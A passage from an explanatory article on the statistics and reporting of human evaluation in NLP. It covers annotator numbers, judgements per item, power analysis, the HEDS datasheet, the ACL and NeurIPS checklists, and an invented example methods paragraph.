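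Annotator populations also changed between studies, even where the laboratories tried to match them. The original translation study used linguists in Zurich, and the repeat used students from two German universities, one of whom studied public health. With two annotators per study, nobody can separate the effect of background from differences between individuals.

Some disagreements are too large for ordinary differences between annotators to explain. In a study of meeting summaries with four annotators, the human-written summaries scored 4.70 out of 5 originally, 4.60 in one repeat and 2.40 in the other. If individual annotators' average scores had a standard deviation of one point, a gap of 2.3 between two panels of four would be more than three standard errors. The gap more likely comes from a different understanding of the task or an error in running it.

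To separate these causes, laboratories would have to repeat the same corrected experiment with small and large panels, as ReproHum originally planned. Belz and Thomson consider larger repeats but say it isn't clear whether to add annotators, outputs or both. For a study that began with three annotators, the variance formula implies that adding annotators would help more than adding outputs, even if the total number of judgements stays the same. The original result would still have a large error, so if the repeat disagreed with it, that would not show that the repeat had gone wrong.

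## What papers report about their annotators, and what the standards ask for

ReproHum's organisers recovered few of the details missing from published papers, even after writing to the authors, so readers mostly have to rely on what a paper reports. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers in full to find out how much they report.

### Three annotators and no power analysis

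The researchers began with 9,172 papers published between 2023 and 2025 at ACL and its sister conferences. They used keyword searches and a majority vote among three language models to find 1,891 papers that appeared to involve both generating long free-form text, such as summaries or stories, and having people judge it. They excluded machine translation and code. They then drew 356 of the papers from 2024 and 2025, of which 284 met both conditions. ACL 2024 supplied 135 of the 356, so the results lean towards that conference.

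A coder checked each paper against 20 criteria covering the task, the annotation and the analysis. The coding was lenient in that a paper got credit for any information on a criterion, even if it was not enough to repeat the study. Coders looked only at the first human evaluation in each paper.

| What the paper reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Qualities that annotators judged | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
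| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Any demographic information about annotators | 71% |
| Instructions to annotators | 52% |
| Agreement | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Payment | 29% |
| A standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
| A power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

More than half of the papers met seven or fewer of the 20 criteria. Among those that gave the number of annotators, the median was three, and just over half had two or three. The median number of items was 170, ranging from 10 to 23,040. Only 51% of the papers with more than one annotator reported agreement.

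With the newspaper's variances, a correct analysis of a study with three annotators and 170 articles would find a significant difference only if the gap were about one point or more on the seven-point scale. A power analysis that accounted for annotators would have shown this before data collection.

The median of three should be the total number of annotators in a study, because Mei and colleagues' codebook has a separate question for the number per item. But the question about the total reads only "Number of annotators", so a coder who read that three annotators scored each summary may have entered three, even if 300 people did the scoring.

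The number of annotators per item is not among the 20 criteria, and the paper doesn't report how many papers gave it. The codebook also has no question about allocation, so the 77% can't be read as the share of papers with a clear design. In Steen and Markert's older survey, fewer studies gave the full design than gave the total number of annotators.

The survey is an annotation study too, with N = 284, K = 1 and J = 5. Five people practised on the same 15 papers and then worked on separate batches. Splitting the work let them cover more papers, but the results depend on how strictly each person read. On the last five practice papers, the three student coders matched the two lead authors on 81% of the yes-or-no questions.

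An appendix gives the 77% a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, which is far too small. That figure is the standard deviation of the bootstrap results divided by the square root of 500, the number of resamples. It measures only how much the bootstrap average would vary if the bootstrap were rerun on the same data. For a share of 77% among 284 papers, the standard error is about 2.5 points, before allowing for differences between the coders.

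Human judgements are also now used to check language models that grade other models' outputs. According to the survey's automatic filter, the share of long-form papers with human evaluation fell from 66% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Papers in which people and language models judged the same qualities made up 4% of those at the EMNLP conference in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Checking a model's grades for individual outputs requires several human judgements per item, so it is more of a problem that the 20 criteria omit the number of judgements per item.

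### Reporting since 2018

Researchers complained about missing details well before these papers appeared. Van der Lee and colleagues set out best practices for human evaluation in 2019. In *Twenty years of confusion in human evaluation* (2020), Howcroft and colleagues called for evaluation sheets and standardised definitions. Card, Henderson and colleagues warned the same year that typical studies had too little statistical power.

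In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined whether reporting has improved by using a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. The tasks include building datasets as well as evaluating systems.

| What the paper gave | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of items | 88% | 85% |
| Total number of annotators | 49% | 68% |
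| Annotators per item | 69% | 63% |
| Items per annotator | 16% | 25% |

Papers have become much more likely to report the number of annotators (J) and slightly less likely to report the number of judgements per item (K). Part of the rise in reporting of J may come from a change in who does the judging rather than from greater care. Crowdsourcing fell from 47% of tasks to 25%, while specified groups such as students, experts and colleagues rose from 32% to 53%. Researchers who recruit three colleagues know how many annotators they had, but those who post a task on a crowdsourcing platform have to count the accounts afterwards, and some never do.

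The last row of the table probably understates how often readers can work out the number of items per annotator. The model had instructions to record only explicit statements, so a paper saying that the same three people judged all 100 items might not be counted as reporting it. This row is also the least reliable. On a test set of 72 tasks, the model's answers about items per annotator had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.25 against the agreed human labels, and two human readers agreed with each other no better.

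Throughout the period, papers that used people to evaluate a model gave less detail than those that used them to build a dataset. Kunilovskaya and colleagues find this worrying because such evaluations often support a paper's central claim. They searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation. Such papers may describe their annotators more fully than others, so the percentages could be too high for the field as a whole.

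### Filling in the Human Evaluation Datasheet

The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is a form researchers use to describe a single experiment. The first version dates from 2021, and Belz and Thomson (2024) present the third in *HEDS 3.0*. They recommend completing the form before the experiment starts, as a preregistration (a public record of the plan), and updating it if something changes.

Suppose the newspaper plans a block design like Steen and Markert's, with 100 articles, three judgements per article and 60 annotators. Its answers to the main questions about outputs, evaluators and analysis might look like this:

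| Question, in brief | The newspaper's answer |
|---|---|
| 3.1.1 Number of outputs per system | 100 |
| 3.1.2 How the researchers selected them | At random, by a script |
| 3.1.3 Method and result of the power analysis | Simulation based on a pilot; 78% power for a difference of 0.4 points |
| 3.2.1 Number of evaluators | 60 |
| 3.2.2 Are they experts? Paid? Known to the researchers? Researchers themselves? | No; yes; no; no |
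| 3.2.3 Recruitment | Invitation on a crowdsourcing platform |
| 3.2.4 Training | Two practice articles |
| 3.3.3 Quality checks | Native speakers only; exclusion after a failed check |
| 4.3.9 How raw scores become results | Average score for each program |
| 4.3.10 Test of significance | t-test |
| 4.3.11 Agreement | Krippendorff's alpha (to be added after the study) |

The form has no question about the number of judgements per item or about allocation. Question 3.1.1 counts every output that at least one person judged, so the answer is 100 whether each article had one reader or 60. Apart from the power figure, the newspaper could give the same answers for every design below. The standard errors again use the newspaper's illustrative variances.

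| Judgements per article | Who did the work | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 annotators with ten articles each | 0.13 |
| 3 | 60 annotators with five articles each | 0.14 |
| 3 | One annotator with all 100 articles, 59 with three or four each | 0.21 |
| 2 | One annotator with all 100 articles, 59 with one or two each | 0.28 |

The last design has a standard error more than twice that of the first, and almost as large as if three people had judged everything. "t-test" is also an incomplete answer, because tests on single judgements, article averages and block averages can have very different false positive rates. A careful researcher could explain this in one of the form's longer text boxes or link to the raw judgements, but the questions don't prompt anyone to.

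Belz and Thomson write that all evaluation experiments should include a power analysis, but none of the 284 papers in the survey met this standard. Their questions about power come under the heading for the sample of outputs, so a researcher could answer them with a calculation based only on the number of articles. That calculation would be badly wrong for a panel of three annotators.

Version 3.0 splits seven of the previous version's questions into smaller ones, including those on power and agreement. It rewords most of the others and replaces some text boxes with lists of options to make answers easier to compare. The only new subject is intra-annotator agreement, or how consistently one person judges the same output twice. This is a useful addition. In the study of mental health chatbots, nobody could tell how much of the three psychiatrists' disagreement was noise, because each had rated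 each response only once.

The form has 62 questions for an experiment on a single quality and 21 more for each further quality, so a study of four qualities like Karpinska and colleagues' would need 125 answers. Belz and Thomson acknowledge that this takes time and effort, but say that the effort falls substantially with each use and that the benefits far outweigh it. They give no timings. They describe the form's use as extensive in the ReproGen and ReproNLP shared tasks, where laboratories filled in the sheets to make sure that a repeat experiment had the same properties as the original. Those laboratories had already agreed to document their work, so their experience is weak evidence of whether an ordinary author would fill in the form voluntarily.

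Two more questions, one on judgements per item and one on the smallest and largest workloads, would add little to a form this long and would remove most of the ambiguity in the table above.

### What the conference checklists cover

Most authors never fill in a datasheet voluntarily, but they do have to complete a checklist to submit a paper. ACL Rolling Review is the service that reviews submissions to ACL and its sister conferences. Section D of ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* has five questions for studies with human annotators or participants:

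- **D1:** whether the paper includes the full text of the instructions, with any screenshots and warnings about risks.
- **D2:** how the authors recruited and paid people, and whether the pay was adequate for where those people live.
- **D3:** whether and how people consented to the use of their data.
- **D4:** whether an ethics board approved the study or exempted it.
- **D5:** the basic demographic and geographic characteristics of the annotators.

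No question in section D of the checklist covers the number of annotators, the number of judgements per item or how items are allocated to annotators, so an author could answer "yes" to every one without reporting how many people took part. Other sections have questions about the number of examples in a dataset and about error bars, but the error-bar question is in the section on computational experiments, and its guidance is about matters such as random seeds.

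The checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has even less on annotators. Item 14 covers instructions, screenshots and pay, and item 15 covers risks to participants and ethics approval. Neither covers the number of annotators or how they were allocated.

Item 7 could help, because it requires authors to state which sources of variation their error bars capture. For a human evaluation, this would ideally mean stating whether the error bars allow for a different set of annotators, a different set of items, or both. Readers could then tell whether a claim about people in general uses the right standard error. But the examples in the guidance are all about training and running models, such as the train/test split, so authors may not realise that annotators are also a source of variation.

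| Standard | Number of items | Judgements per item | Total annotators | Allocation | Power analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 criteria of Mei and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The datasheet of Belz and Thomson | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The minimum that Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The checklist of ACL Rolling Review | For datasets | No | No | No | No |
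| The checklist of NeurIPS | No | No | No | No | No |

The two checklists mostly cover how researchers treat annotators and whether someone else could set up the same task. Pay and consent matter even when they don't affect the results, but a paper can satisfy both checklists without reporting enough for readers to calculate a standard error.

In 2011, Kottner and colleagues published the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) for health research. Researchers who follow them report the planned and actual numbers of raters, subjects and repeated observations, and explain how they chose the sample size. When every rater assesses every subject, as is common in agreement studies, these numbers describe the whole design. They would tell readers less about a crowdsourced evaluation in which annotators judge different numbers of items.

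### Answers that nobody audits

Mei and colleagues object that authors complete checklists without outside validation and that reviewers rarely audit the answers. Where ReproHum found unequal workloads, the authors could have ticked "yes" to a question about workloads, and reviewers would have had no reason to doubt them.

Both conferences also accept "no" as a checklist answer if it comes with a justification, and an honest "no" isn't grounds for rejection. This encourages honesty, but it also makes it easy to disclose that information is missing without supplying it.

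Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting improved when the ACL checklist arrived in 2022. They gave each annotation task a score for the share of relevant details it reported and fitted a trend with a possible break in 2022. The scores had been rising since 2018. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement in 2022, and the scores rose more slowly afterwards. The differences between conferences shrank, which may mean that the checklist helped the weaker ones catch up.

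Their figures for individual details are also mixed. The share of tasks with information on pay rose from 38% before 2022 to 63% afterwards, and the share with instructions complete enough to reuse rose from 20% to 40%. The checklist covers both of these, but not the total number of annotators, and the share of tasks reporting that number rose by 19 points, almost as much as the share with instructions. Authors seem to have given more detail in general, and a comparison of two periods can't show how much the checklist contributed. NeurIPS had also introduced its checklist in 2021, so some authors may have changed their habits before the ACL version existed.

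Publishing the answers could make them more accurate. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that completed checklists would appear with accepted papers, starting with EMNLP 2025. Misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. The 2026 NeurIPS template also makes the checklist part of the paper, and the final version is public. Readers who know the field can then compare the answers with the paper, which is a weak audit but better than none. The ACL change came too late to affect data that end in 2025 very much.

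Software could do some of the checking. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a NeurIPS trial of a language model that checks papers against the checklist. Such a tool can flag a paper that never gives the number of annotators, if the checklist includes that question, but it can't detect that a stated number is false.

Numbers are easier to audit than ticks, however, because they have to add up. If 100 articles have three judgements each, the annotators' workloads must sum to 300. In the survey of 284 papers, five coders each read between 50 and 138 papers, so their workloads sum to at least 138 + 4 × 50, or 338. The total exceeds 284, so it must include papers that the researchers later excluded. A reader can find and resolve this discrepancy only because the paper gives the smallest and largest workloads.

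The best argument for checklists is that they can improve a study's design, even if nobody audits the answers. ACL Rolling Review encourages authors to look at the questions early, while they can still change the study. A researcher who has to write down the largest workload before starting may decide to cap it. One who has to say which sources of variation the error bars cover may notice that three annotators are too few. Neither checklist currently has questions about the design, so these would have to be added to get such benefits.

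### A methods paragraph that shows the design

Reporting the full design takes little space. Mei and colleagues offer a one-paragraph description of their own survey as a minimum template. It covers the codebook, the five annotators, their training and their agreement, but not how many people coded each paper. A reader who saw only the template would know N and J but couldn't tell whether all five annotators coded every paper or only one person coded each paper. The template's agreement figures also differ from those in the body of the paper. For the yes-or-no questions, the template gives 73% agreement and a Cohen's kappa (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.54, while the body gives 81% and 0.51.

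A paper on a fully crossed study can report how items were allocated in one sentence, such as "The same three annotators judged all 100 articles." For an open crowdsourcing task, the paper should report the smallest, median and largest workloads, and whether annotators could take as many items as they liked.

A paper should also give the number of annotators recruited, the number kept and the rule for excluding the rest. Item counts and workloads should include only the judgements kept in the analysis. Where privacy allows, researchers can publish a file with one row per judgement, showing the item, the system, the score and an anonymous code for the annotator. Anyone could then reconstruct the allocation and rerun the analysis, even if the paper left something out.

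The following invented paragraph describes the newspaper's study after it finished. One annotator dropped out, so the final number is 61 instead of the 60 on the datasheet.

> We compared the coherence of summaries by programs A and B. A script drew 100 articles at random from those we published last year (N = 100), and three annotators judged each one (K = 3), which gave 300 pairs of scores. We divided the articles into 20 blocks of five and randomly assigned three annotators to each block. They scored both summaries of every article in their block from 1 to 7, in random order and without knowing which program had written them. Nobody worked on more than one block. One annotator left after three articles and a replacement judged the other two, so 61 people contributed (J = 61), each judging between two and five articles. We recruited native English speakers on Prolific and paid them £4 for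 about 20 minutes. Before the analysis, we replaced four other people who failed an attention check we had specified in advance, and the totals above exclude them. We chose the sample size using simulations based on a pilot, in which it gave 78% power to detect a difference of 0.4 points. To allow for differences between annotators and between articles, we averaged the 15 differences between A and B within each block and ran a t-test on the 20 block averages. A scored 0.42 points higher than B (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.71). Krippendorff's alpha for individual scores was 0.24. The result applies to people like those we recruited, who may differ from our subscribers. All scores are available online with an anonymous code for each annotator.
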